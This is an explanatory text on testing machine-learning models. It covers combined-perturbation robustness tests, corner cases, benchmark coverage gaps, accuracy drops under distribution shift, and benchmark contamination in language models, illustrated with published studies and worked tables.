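*M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, November 2026) measured what a reduced set of tests misses by also running the complete set. It took 1,500 questions about images and changed the image, the question or both. The five kinds of image change included blur and compression, and the five kinds of text change included typing errors and odd capitalization. Each kind had four strengths, so every original had 20 changed images and 20 changed questions, which made 400 pairs. Adding the 40 inputs with only one change and the unchanged original gave 441 inputs per question,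 and about 2.6 million responses in total from four models.

In one example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the image was slightly blurred and when only the question was changed to include look-alike characters, such as "0" for "o". With both changes, it answered "Brown".

For each model, Wan and Wang selected the questions it answered correctly in the unchanged version and under all 40 single changes. They then checked how many of these the model failed under at least one combination of changes.

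| Model | Questions that passed all single changes | Failed under some combination | Combined inputs failed | Residual failure after the 25 strongest combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 0.51% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 0.42% | 11.4% |
| LLaVA | 550 | 21.3% | 0.30% | 8.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 1.05% | 42.3% |

The two middle columns are compatible because the model had 400 chances to fail on each question. Qwen2.5-VL failed on 1,111 of 216,000 combined inputs (0.51%), and those failures were spread over 155 questions (28.7% of those tested), about seven for each. Neither percentage is a failure rate in use, though 0.51% would be close to that rate for these questions if users sent all 400 combinations equally often. Both leave out the questions that the model had already failed in a simpler version.

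The last column covers the case of a tester who cannot run 400 combinations and runs only the 25 that pair each kind of image change with each kind of text change at full strength. Wan and Wang evaluate this smaller suite with two measures. Discovery is the share of affected questions that the suite finds. Residual failure is the share of questions that pass the suite but fail under some other combination.

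For Qwen2.5-VL, the 25 strongest combinations found 92 of the 155 affected questions, so discovery was 59%. The other 448 of the 540 questions passed, but 63 of them failed under other combinations, so residual failure was 14.1%. Running all 100 combinations in which both changes had equal strength reduced residual failure to 8.1%.

A model can pass the strongest version of a change and fail a weaker one because the researchers generated each strength separately. A strong typing error may fall on a harmless letter while a weaker one damages an important word. For Qwen2.5-VL, lowering the text change one level from the highest strength exposed more than half of the affected questions that the strongest combinations had missed.

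Random variation between runs explains little of the gap. When the researchers repeated every failed combination for the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, compared with 0.3% to 0.6% of matching inputs that had passed. Grading errors matter somewhat more. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 failures that were each the only failure found for its question, and judged 57 (80%) valid after resolving disputes about synonyms and answer formats.

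The study also tested pairwise coverage. If the kind and strength of each change are treated as four factors, 25 combinations are enough to include every pair of values. The table shows discovery for different ways of choosing 25 combinations. Unlike the fixed set of 25 above, each method skipped inputs identical to earlier ones and continued until it had used its budget.

| Method of choosing 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
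|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise coverage, average of 64 designs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 80% | 80% |

Pairwise coverage did better than random choice but worse than starting with the strongest changes. This fits its guarantee, which covers only pairs of factors, whereas many failures depended on all four factors, the kind and strength of each of the two changes. The learned order worked best because the models tended to fail on the same combinations. However, it needs complete results from other models, and collecting those from scratch took more than 300,000 calls, so it mainly suits developers who already have results from earlier models.

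All four models are small by late-2026 standards, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger models may have fewer such gaps. But the 400 combinations cover only some of what can go wrong. When the test used three kinds of image change and three kinds of text change instead of five of each, the average share of Qwen2.5-VL's questions affected was 16.4% instead of 28.7%. Adding more kinds of change could raise the share for these questions but not lower it.

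### Average cases and corner cases

The residual failures in M³-Test involve ordinary blur and typing errors. Other failures are rarer and more dangerous, and Rostamzadeh and colleagues at Google Research argued in 2021 that testers should look for them directly. They warn that a model with 99% accuracy can have severe vulnerabilities in the remaining 1%, and that focusing on average accuracy discourages developers from investigating. They compare this with conventional software, where programmers write unit tests that each check a small piece of code for a failure they can foresee.

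They recommend designing test cases for a task's corner cases and ranking them by how severe a failure would be in the setting where people will use the system. They also recommend testing the model together with the system's other components, since errors can compound in ways that testing the model alone would miss.

If a dangerous condition occurs once in 10,000 uses and the model always fails under it, a random test of 1,000 items has only about a 10% chance of including it. The condition adds just 0.01 percentage points to the true failure rate. Twenty test items chosen to meet this condition would expose the problem.

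But as with any debug test, those 20 failures would not provide a failure rate. Targeted search can also lead developers to fix the wrong bugs. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. A single bug that causes a failure every five years produces as many failures as 1,000 of these. If a search finds only the rare kind, fixing many of them may barely improve reliability. Zhao and colleagues' models show that neither targeted search nor testing under ordinary conditions is always better.

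The objection is strongest when failures are about equally harmful. In a fleet of 100,000 vehicles running constantly, a bug that causes one failure per 5,000 years of operation would cause about 20 failures a year. If each failure could kill someone, finding the bug would be very valuable, even though it hardly affects the average.

Testers can use both random items and corner cases, provided that they keep the results separate. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, note that a test set may include items picked deliberately to check a particular requirement. Suppose a model fails on 9 of 900 random items and on 40 of 100 corner cases. The pooled rate of 4.9% does not describe any real population of inputs. The random items give an estimated failure rate of 1.0%, and the corner cases give a list of 40 failures to investigate. Importance sampling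 could include the corner cases in the estimated rate, but only if the tester knew how often each one occurs in use.

### Recording the gaps

Readers of a benchmark score can allow for untested conditions only if the benchmark's makers describe them, and many do not. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 language-model benchmarks for ways they could mislead someone deciding whether to use a model. It lists 57 such problems and 196 countermeasures. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, gives a benchmark points for how much its countermeasures reduce the likelihood or severity of each problem.

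Comprehensiveness was among the weakest areas, with no benchmark scoring above 59 out of 100. The makers of 16 of the 26 benchmarks had done nothing to avoid defining the task more broadly than their test items cover. McGregor and colleagues observe that any benchmark could score well on comprehensiveness by narrowing its claims to what its items cover. The scores rest on expert judgment. Five reviewers who scored the same benchmark separately reached only moderate agreement, and some of the researchers also helped to create three of the benchmarks, including the one with the highest average score.

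Safety benchmarks also have limited coverage. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 (81%) tested only risks that researchers already knew and had defined in advance. Just two looked for entirely unforeseen behavior. The researchers recommend that each benchmark include a section on the types of risk it covers and excludes and its assumptions about how people will use the system. Only 72 (34%) were explicit about this. For example, a benchmark of attempts to trick a model into harmful answers might state that it excludes manipulation over several turns of conversation.

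Yu and colleagues also want benchmark makers to call a result an "observed frequency" rather than the "probability" of unsafe behavior, since the figure depends on the chosen prompts. Where usage data exist, they suggest combining the result with how often each kind of request occurs in practice. In their illustration, the resulting risk estimates differed by a factor of ten between systems with similar benchmark scores.

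A tester could record the voting assistant's coverage gaps in the same table as its results. The shares and results below are invented, and the bounds are 95% upper bounds on the failure rate for tests without failures.

| Kind of use | Share of use | Clean test items | Upper bound on failure rate | Contribution to overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions in English | 90% | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
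| Single questions in Spanish | 5% | 60 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| Long conversations | 4% | 0 | 100% | 4.0% |
| Types absent from the log | 1% | 0 | 100% | 1.0% |
| All | 100% | 1,060 | | 5.5% |

Long conversations make up 4% of use but account for most of the total bound. Sixty long conversations without a failure would cut this contribution to 0.2% and the total to 1.7%, while another 1,000 English questions would lower the total by less than 0.2 points. Each row's bound holds with 95% confidence on its own, so a tester who wants 95% confidence in the total needs stricter bounds for the rows. The last row is a Good-Turing estimate, and only a longer log can make it more certain.

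## How far does accuracy fall when the data change?

The voting assistant's test included no long conversations. But accuracy can also fall on inputs that closely resemble the test items, and how far it falls depends on what has changed.

| Kind of change | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample | New photographs that researchers collect by the original recipe | The intended mix of inputs |
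| Natural shift | Scans from another hospital, or pictures from a different camera or place | The task |
| Synthetic corruption | Blur or noise that software adds to test photographs | The underlying photographs |
| Changed wording or numbers | A word problem about 9 apples instead of 5 | The method of solution |

The same fall in accuracy can look small or large depending on how it is reported. A drop from 93% to 85% is a loss of 8 percentage points, or 8.6% of the original accuracy, but it more than doubles the error rate, from 7% to 15%. The new items may also be harder than the old ones, in which case even a perfectly robust model could score lower.

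### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane and frog. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. By 2018, researchers had been comparing and tuning models on the same test images for almost a decade, and nobody knew how accurate those models would be on new images.

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) repeated the process that produced the original test set. CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 search keywords.

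1. The researchers found the keyword of every CIFAR-10 image and listed the 25 most common ones in each class. For airplanes, the most common was "stealth bomber".
2. One researcher took the role of the original student labelers and picked about 9,000 unused images under those keywords, following the original instructions.
3. A second researcher removed unclear images.
4. They drew about 2,000 images in the original keyword proportions and removed near-duplicates, including any of existing CIFAR-10 images.
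5. Only then did they run classifiers on the new set.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, then did the same for ImageNet. They gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals. Crowd workers saw these mixed with original ImageNet images in grids of 48 and selected the images that showed a given object. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it, out of at least ten. The researchers used the workers' selections to estimate the selection frequencies of the original images, then drew ten new images per class to match them.

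All the models did worse on the new images. Dividing the new error rate by the original one gives the last column.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Fall in points | Error rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
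| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 |

PyramidNet, the best CIFAR-10 model, lost the fewest percentage points of accuracy, but its error rate nearly tripled because it started with so few errors. The ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, PNASNet went from first place to third, ResNet-152 stayed 21st and AlexNet stayed 64th.

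### Three possible causes of the gap

Let *S* be the original test set and *D* the distribution it came from, and let *S′* and *D′* be their new counterparts. If *L* is a model's error rate, the rise in error splits into three parts:

*L*(*S′*) − *L*(*S*) = [*L*(*S′*) − *L*(*D′*)] + [*L*(*D′*) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*S*)]

The term *L*(*S′*) − *L*(*D′*) is sampling error, the chance difference that comes from which new images were drawn. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval is at most about ±1 point and the 99.99% interval is at most about ±2 points, so sampling error cannot explain a fall of 11 points.

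*L*(*D*) − *L*(*S*) is the adaptivity gap. It is positive if researchers have tuned their models to the original test images, as a developer does by picking the best of twenty versions by test score. Recht and colleagues reasoned that later models had gone through more of this tuning, so their gains should shrink on new images. Instead, each point of accuracy gained on the original test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. This is good evidence against tuning as the main cause of the accuracy drop, but it can't rule out tuning that inflated every model's score by the same amount.

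That leaves the distribution gap, *L*(*D′*) − *L*(*D*), since the new images may differ systematically from the old ones. To test this, Recht and colleagues drew two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates. Average accuracy had fallen by 11.8 points on the first set, which matched the original selection frequencies. It fell by only 3.2 points on a set that required a selection frequency of at least 70%, and rose by 2.1 points on a set of the ten most frequently selected images in each class. All three sets had correct labels, yet the choice of selection rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the full range of accuracy among the convolutional networks released after AlexNet.

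### A bias that made the new ImageNet images harder

The matched set was harder than the original, even though its selection frequencies were the same. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed why in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. They compare the matching to sorting coins. Suppose one pile holds coins that always land heads and another holds fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps those with ten heads, they will keep about one in 1,024 of the fair coins. A fair coin that is kept looks identical to a rigged one, but its next ten flips would almost certainly include tails.

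Ten workers per image also give a noisy measurement. Flickr candidates were more often unclear than ImageNet's images, which had already been screened. A candidate that eight of ten workers selected was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to be an unclear image that scored high by chance.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model in which two numbers, α and β, describe the spread of selection frequencies among the Flickr candidates. With *n* workers per image, a share (α + β)/(*n* + α + β) of the matched set still follows the Flickr distribution. If α and β are both 2 and *n* is 10, that share is 4/14, or 29%. Adding workers shrinks this share but never brings it to zero.

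They then showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. In the earlier measurements, the new images had a slightly higher average, 73% against 71%. Reweighting the new images to match the original frequencies reduced the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. The measurements from 40 workers were still noisy, and a statistical model that allowed for this noise reduced the fall to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

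About 8.1 of the 11.7 points therefore came from new images that were harder for people to recognize too. The other 3.6 may reflect another difference between the images, tuning to the test set, or bias that the correction missed, such as differences between workers. After the correction, the relation between old and new accuracy is still nearly linear, but its slope falls from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09. Newer ImageNet models therefore no longer gain more accuracy on the new images than on the old ones, though there is still no clear sign that they gain less.

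This correction does not apply to CIFAR-10, where the researchers matched the new images to the old ones by known keywords instead of noisy votes. Among the images that models misclassified most often, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between old and new. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore better evidence that small changes in a test set can lower models' accuracy without making the task harder for people.

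### Scoring synthetic corruption

A corruption benchmark alters the original test photographs, so the tester knows exactly what changed, whereas new photographs differ from the old ones in many ways at once. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the template for these benchmarks. It applies 15 types of corruption, including motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity.

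Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. Let *E*(*s*, *c*) be a model's error rate under corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error is

CE(*c*) = Σₛ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σₛ *E*_AlexNet(*s*, *c*)

and the average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. An mCE of 100% means that the model does as badly as AlexNet, whatever its actual error rate. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, has an mCE of 76.7%. On clean images its error rate is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%, a ratio of only 55%, so its advantage shrinks considerably under corruption.

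A second score, the relative mCE, subtracts the clean error rate from each corrupted one before dividing. Suppose blur raises AlexNet's average error from 43.5% to 80% and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to 60%. ResNet-50's corruption error is 60/80 = 75%, an apparent improvement over AlexNet, but its relative corruption error is 36.1/36.5 = 99%, because blur adds almost the same number of points to both error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern, with almost no progress in relative robustness from AlexNet to the ResNets.

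Neither score estimates how often a model will fail in use, because both give all 15 corruptions equal weight, while a camera in a dry city may hardly ever record snow. The results also depend on developers not training on the same corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage such training because, in earlier experiments, training on one kind of blur did not prepare a model for other kinds.

### Gradual shifts and failure points

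Realistic snow is harder to add to a photograph with software than convincing blur, so Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, generated test images with Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text. For each object class and each kind of shift, they trained a small add-on to the model. By gradually increasing its strength, they could go from a dusting of snow to an object almost buried in it. The benchmark has six weather shifts and eight style shifts, such as cartoons and paintings, and they tested more than 40 classifiers on it.

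The gradual scale makes it possible to define a failure point, the smallest strength at which a model misclassifies a given image. If *X*(*s*) is the image at strength *s* and *c* is its correct class, the failure point is

min{*s* : *f*(*X*(*s*)) ≠ *c*}

Under snow, failure points were spread over the whole scale. With cartoons, most of them clustered around a strength of 1.5, possibly because the models began to predict ImageNet's "comic book" class. The ranking of the models also changed with strength. A standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other models on mildly painted images but more on heavily painted ones, so an average over all strengths would hide the difference. The failure point records only the first failure, so it also hides any recovery at a higher strength.

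A strong shift can also change an image so much that it no longer shows the right class. Dünkel and colleagues filtered out such images, and people who checked the filtered set found that about 1% of its images still did not show the right class. An object under heavy snow may still be harder for people to recognize, even in an image that passes the filter.

A classifier trained on OOD-CV, a dataset of real photographs that records weather conditions separately, stayed at about 95% accuracy on the generated weather images up to a strength of 1.5, then declined, most steeply in fog. Its accuracy on the dataset's real bad-weather photographs was lower still. Dünkel and colleagues attribute much of this difference to image quality, size and noise, which changed along with the weather. The generated images are more useful to a developer who wants to know why a model fails, but they may understate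 how far accuracy would fall under a natural shift.

### Unfamiliar driving scenes and disturbed robots

Researchers can also study shifts without collecting new data, by holding out an unusual part of an existing dataset. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 45,000 driving scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles, using models that predict how road users will move. In one experiment, the researchers held out the 15% of scenes with the most background road users, which people had judged irrelevant to the vehicle's behavior. They then deleted these road users from the held-out scenes, which ideally would not affect the predictions.

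The Wayformer model makes several predictions for each path, and its error is the distance between the endpoint of the best prediction and the true position. This error rose from 2.43 to 2.94 meters, or 21%, compared with only 0.9% under an ordinary random split. But the error of a naive predictor that ignores the map and all other road users also rose, by 12%. The deletion can't have affected that predictor, so the held-out scenes were probably harder to predict, and only part of Wayformer's 21% increase reflects fragility.

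*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 models that control robot arms on simulated tabletop tasks, to which it applied 42 kinds of change. Twenty-two of these, such as moving an object or the camera, came before the robot started and lowered success rates by 25.1 to 41.8 points. The other 20 came while the robot was working and lowered success rates by an average of 26.5 points.

Which model appears more robust can depend on whether the drop in success rate is measured in percentage points or relative to the original rate. With changes made before the task started, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 64.6% to 33.9%, a drop of 30.7 points, or 48%. The rate for its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 97.1% to 58.9%, a larger drop in points (38.2) but a smaller relative drop (39%).

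Reviewers checked that every altered task was still possible, but an obstacle in the robot's path makes a task harder for any controller. Other failures are more informative because added difficulty cannot explain them. When the researchers removed the target object, models still performed the grasping motion, and when they replaced the instruction with meaningless tokens, the robot arms moved almost as before. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that these examples alone do not prove memorization.

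### New numbers and new problems for language models

For language models, the best-known replication concerns GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model. They matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

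Some models' accuracy was up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time scored nearly the same on both. The new problems were not harder for people, who solved an average of 4.36 of them in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 of the old ones. Two older models that had not been trained on GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets. Accuracy tended to fall further for models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized them. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

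Writing problems by hand is slow. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts to generate them from templates. For one of these, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), people turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable values. In *VeRA*, a language model writes the templates. Given "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob", it produces a sentence with blanks, a program that draws suitable names and numbers, and a program that calculates the answer by subtraction. The researchers use the answer program only if it reproduces the known answer to the original problem.

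Cheng and colleagues compared 16 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on original problems and new variants. AIME is a difficult high-school mathematics competition, and Beyond-AIME is a less widely used set that is at least as hard.

| Benchmark | Original problems | New variants | Change in points | Models that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 | 1 of 16 |
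| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 | 16 of 16 |

On AIME 2024, the models' accuracy fell by 17% in relative terms, and their error rate nearly doubled. They sometimes reused a feature of the original solution that no longer worked with the new numbers. Familiarity with the original problems seems a more likely explanation than general fragility to new numbers, because the same procedure barely affected accuracy on Beyond-AIME. AIME 2024 had also been in circulation longer than AIME 2025, where accuracy fell half as much after edits of about the same size. GSM8K had circulated more widely than either, but its problems are easy enough that the models also solve new variants.

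The comparison between the two years is less secure than the table suggests. Cheng and colleagues' 95% interval for the AIME 2024 drop, 11.4 to 17.0 points, reflects variation among models but not the uncertainty from having only 30 problems. A difference of 7 points between the years is equivalent to about two problems out of 30. Variants written by two other language models put the two years in the same order, but they were based on the same 60 problems. A few AIME 2024 problems with unusually convenient original numbers could have enlarged the gap.

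*VeRA* also made deliberately harder variants by changing the calculation. Accuracy fell from 84.9% on 14 AIME 2024 problems to 58.6% on their harder variants. This drop reflects the added difficulty as well as any loss of familiarity, so it should not count as a robustness failure.

Coding agents show a similar fall in accuracy, though the check on task difficulty is weaker. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two models on 89 software tasks and on modified versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, a relative drop of 18%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, a relative drop of 19%. There is no measure of how hard the modified tasks are for people or for models that never saw the originals, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from familiarity with the original tasks and how much from a difference in difficulty.

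### Separating contamination from fragility

Contamination means that a model's training data include test items or close copies of them. Those items are no longer held out, and the model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. A fragile model, by contrast, fails when an input changes, even if it was never trained on the original.

*CoEval* (2026) shows how fresh questions can separate these causes. The researchers trained a small model to memorize 200 public science questions and then tested it on 100 fresh ones on similar material.

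| | Memorized questions | Fresh questions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 62.5% | 53% | 9.5 |
| Contaminated model | 100% | 74% | 26 |

The clean model also did worse on the fresh questions, so they were somewhat harder. Subtracting its drop in accuracy from the contaminated model's drop leaves about 16 points attributable to memorization. The training also raised accuracy on the fresh questions from 53% to 74%, so the model learned more than memorized answers.

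To show that a model is fragile, the tester also needs to check whether it fails on variants of items that no model has seen, as in Humanity's First Exam's families of reworded items. These variants must be no harder for people than the originals. If accuracy holds on them but falls on variants of published items, contamination is the more likely cause.

Some models write out test items that were not in their prompt, which is direct evidence of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they answered. It counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and reference answer when neither was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems,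 including a typo in the original.

The researchers then marked every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell by 16.6 points, from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The adjusted scores do not estimate ability, because they give no credit for leaked items that a model could have solved anyway. On GSM8K, for example, ERNIE's score dropped from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the items could still earn credit, and ERNIE got 86% of those right (17.2/19.9). It may have trained on some of those items too, since a model can learn from an item without later reciting it, so measuring its ability would require fresh problems.

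Contamination can cause failures when a task changes. One Terminal-Bench task requires an agent to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach. When researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included four vocal ranges that appear only in the hidden tests. Such hidden rules appeared in the model's output while it was solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An earlier audit had found that the model kept applying a hidden rule even after the auditors edited the task to contradict that rule.

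Once new test questions circulate, they can end up in models' training data. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the mathematics platform MathArena regularly draws new questions from recent research papers and retires old editions. *EternalMath* (2026) also builds problems from research papers, and compares accuracy on those published before December 2025, a common end date for models' training data, with accuracy on those published later. Accuracy on the later problems was only negligibly lower, which is some evidence against contamination. However, the two groups come from different papers and may differ in difficulty. Easier later problems could hide some contamination, while harder ones could lower accuracy even without it.

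## Does higher benchmark accuracy bring higher robustness?

When Recht and colleagues retested image classifiers on new photographs, the ranking of the models hardly changed. Many other shifts in the data show the same pattern, so a model with higher benchmark accuracy is usually also more accurate on shifted data. It is much less often robust in the stricter sense of losing less accuracy than other models that started at the same level. For some shifts, the relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data disappears or reverses.

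### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how general the pattern is with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to vision transformers. They trained models on one dataset and measured their accuracy on held-out items from that dataset and on a shifted dataset. They plotted each model's two accuracies against each other and fitted a line. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

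| Original data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another replication | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New ImageNet photographs | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Other camera traps, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
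| Wildlife photographs | Other camera traps, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

The line is straight only after a transformation of both accuracies. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and a point gained near the top means more than one gained in the middle. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes them. The logit transform stretches the scale near both ends:

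logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))

It turns 50% into 0, 90% into 2.2 and 99% into 4.6. The probit transform has a similar effect. It gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a share *x* of the area lies, so 90% becomes 1.28. On the logit scale, the line is

logit(shifted accuracy) = *w* × logit(original accuracy) + *b*

The table shows an invented line with *w* = 0.84 and *b* = −0.63.

| Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop in points | Error rate multiplied by |
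|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34.8% | 15.2 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 52.0% | 18.0 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 77.1% | 12.9 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 96.2% | 2.8 | 3.8 |

These four models lie exactly on the line, so R² is 1, but one of them loses 18 points of accuracy. R² measures how closely the models follow the line, while the drop depends on how far that line lies below the line where accuracy is equal on both sets.

Earlier theory did not predict such precise lines. It bounds the difference between the two accuracies by a measure of the distance between the two distributions. When that distance is large, the bound allows almost any accuracy on the shifted data.

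Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple case. Inputs from two classes form bell-shaped clouds in *d* dimensions, centered at μ and −μ, with spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the inverse of the probit. The shift multiplies the centers by α and the spread by γ, and moves the centers a distance β in a random direction Δ. Accuracy becomes

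Φ((αθ·μ + βθ·Δ)/(γσ‖θ‖))

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the term with Δ shrinks roughly as 1/√*d*. The rest is a straight line through zero:

probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(original accuracy)

If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% (a probit of 1.28) to about 81.5% (a probit of 0.90).

The derivation also suggests when models should depart from the line. The direction of the shift must be unrelated to the model, so an attacker who chooses the shift after studying the models can break the pattern. Pretraining data that contain information about the shift can lift a model above the line. The spread of the data must also keep its shape. When the researchers added noise of equal strength in all directions to CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, meaning that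 it varied along the same directions.

The clearest exception came from Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting breast cancer in tissue images. The shifted images come from another hospital, where staining and imaging differ. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on images from the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

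### Effective robustness

If shifted accuracy usually follows from original accuracy, a high score on shifted data may reflect nothing more than a good model. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtract the accuracy that the line predicts:

ρ(*f*) = acc_shifted(*f*) − β(acc_original(*f*))

Here β is the line fitted to ordinary models, and the residual ρ is the model's effective robustness. The table compares ρ with two simpler measures, using the line from the previous table. The ratio is shifted accuracy divided by original accuracy.

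| Model | Original | Shifted | Drop | Ratio | Line predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 15 | 0.83 | 77% | −2 |
| B | 70% | 62% | 8 | 0.89 | 52% | +10 |
| C | 30% | 21% | 9 | 0.70 | 21% | 0 |
| D | 99% | 96% | 3 | 0.97 | 96% | 0 |

Model A is 13 points more accurate than B on the shifted data, so a user whose inputs resemble those data should choose A. B is more interesting to a developer, because whatever produced its ten extra points might also improve a stronger model.

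The plain drop makes weak models look more robust than they are. C loses fewer points than A only because it had fewer to lose. The ratio can have the same problem. A model that guesses at random between two equally common classes is right half the time before and after the shift, so it gets a perfect score on both measures, with a drop of 0 and a ratio of 1. The line in the simplified theory passes through 50% on both axes, so this model's effective robustness is 0. The ratio can also favor a strong model such as D, which does no better than the line predicts.

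In the driving experiments of Navarro and colleagues, a weak model scored well in this way. They measured stability by comparing each model with a version of itself trained without the controlled shift. In the test with deleted road users, the naive predictor scored 0.954 for stability, ahead of three of the four transformer models. All four transformers did far better than the naive predictor on quality, which compares each model directly with that predictor.

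Some papers call the ratio "effective robustness", which is also the name of the residual. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) does this and points out the clash. Ponnock trained image models to copy which parts of an image a teacher model attends to. Across 15 of these models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.98 with the length of training. When Ponnock recalculated the scores as residuals, the correlation became negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models set the baseline. Models that trained longer were more accurate on shifted data, but by less than their gains on the original data predicted.

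The baseline came from at most 24 models with similar accuracies, too few to estimate a line precisely, but the sign was the same for each choice of baseline. Ponnock's main conclusions come from comparing models with nearly equal original accuracy. At equal accuracy, the drop, the ratio and the residual rank models in the same order, so this comparison is the safest when a tester has no reliable baseline line.

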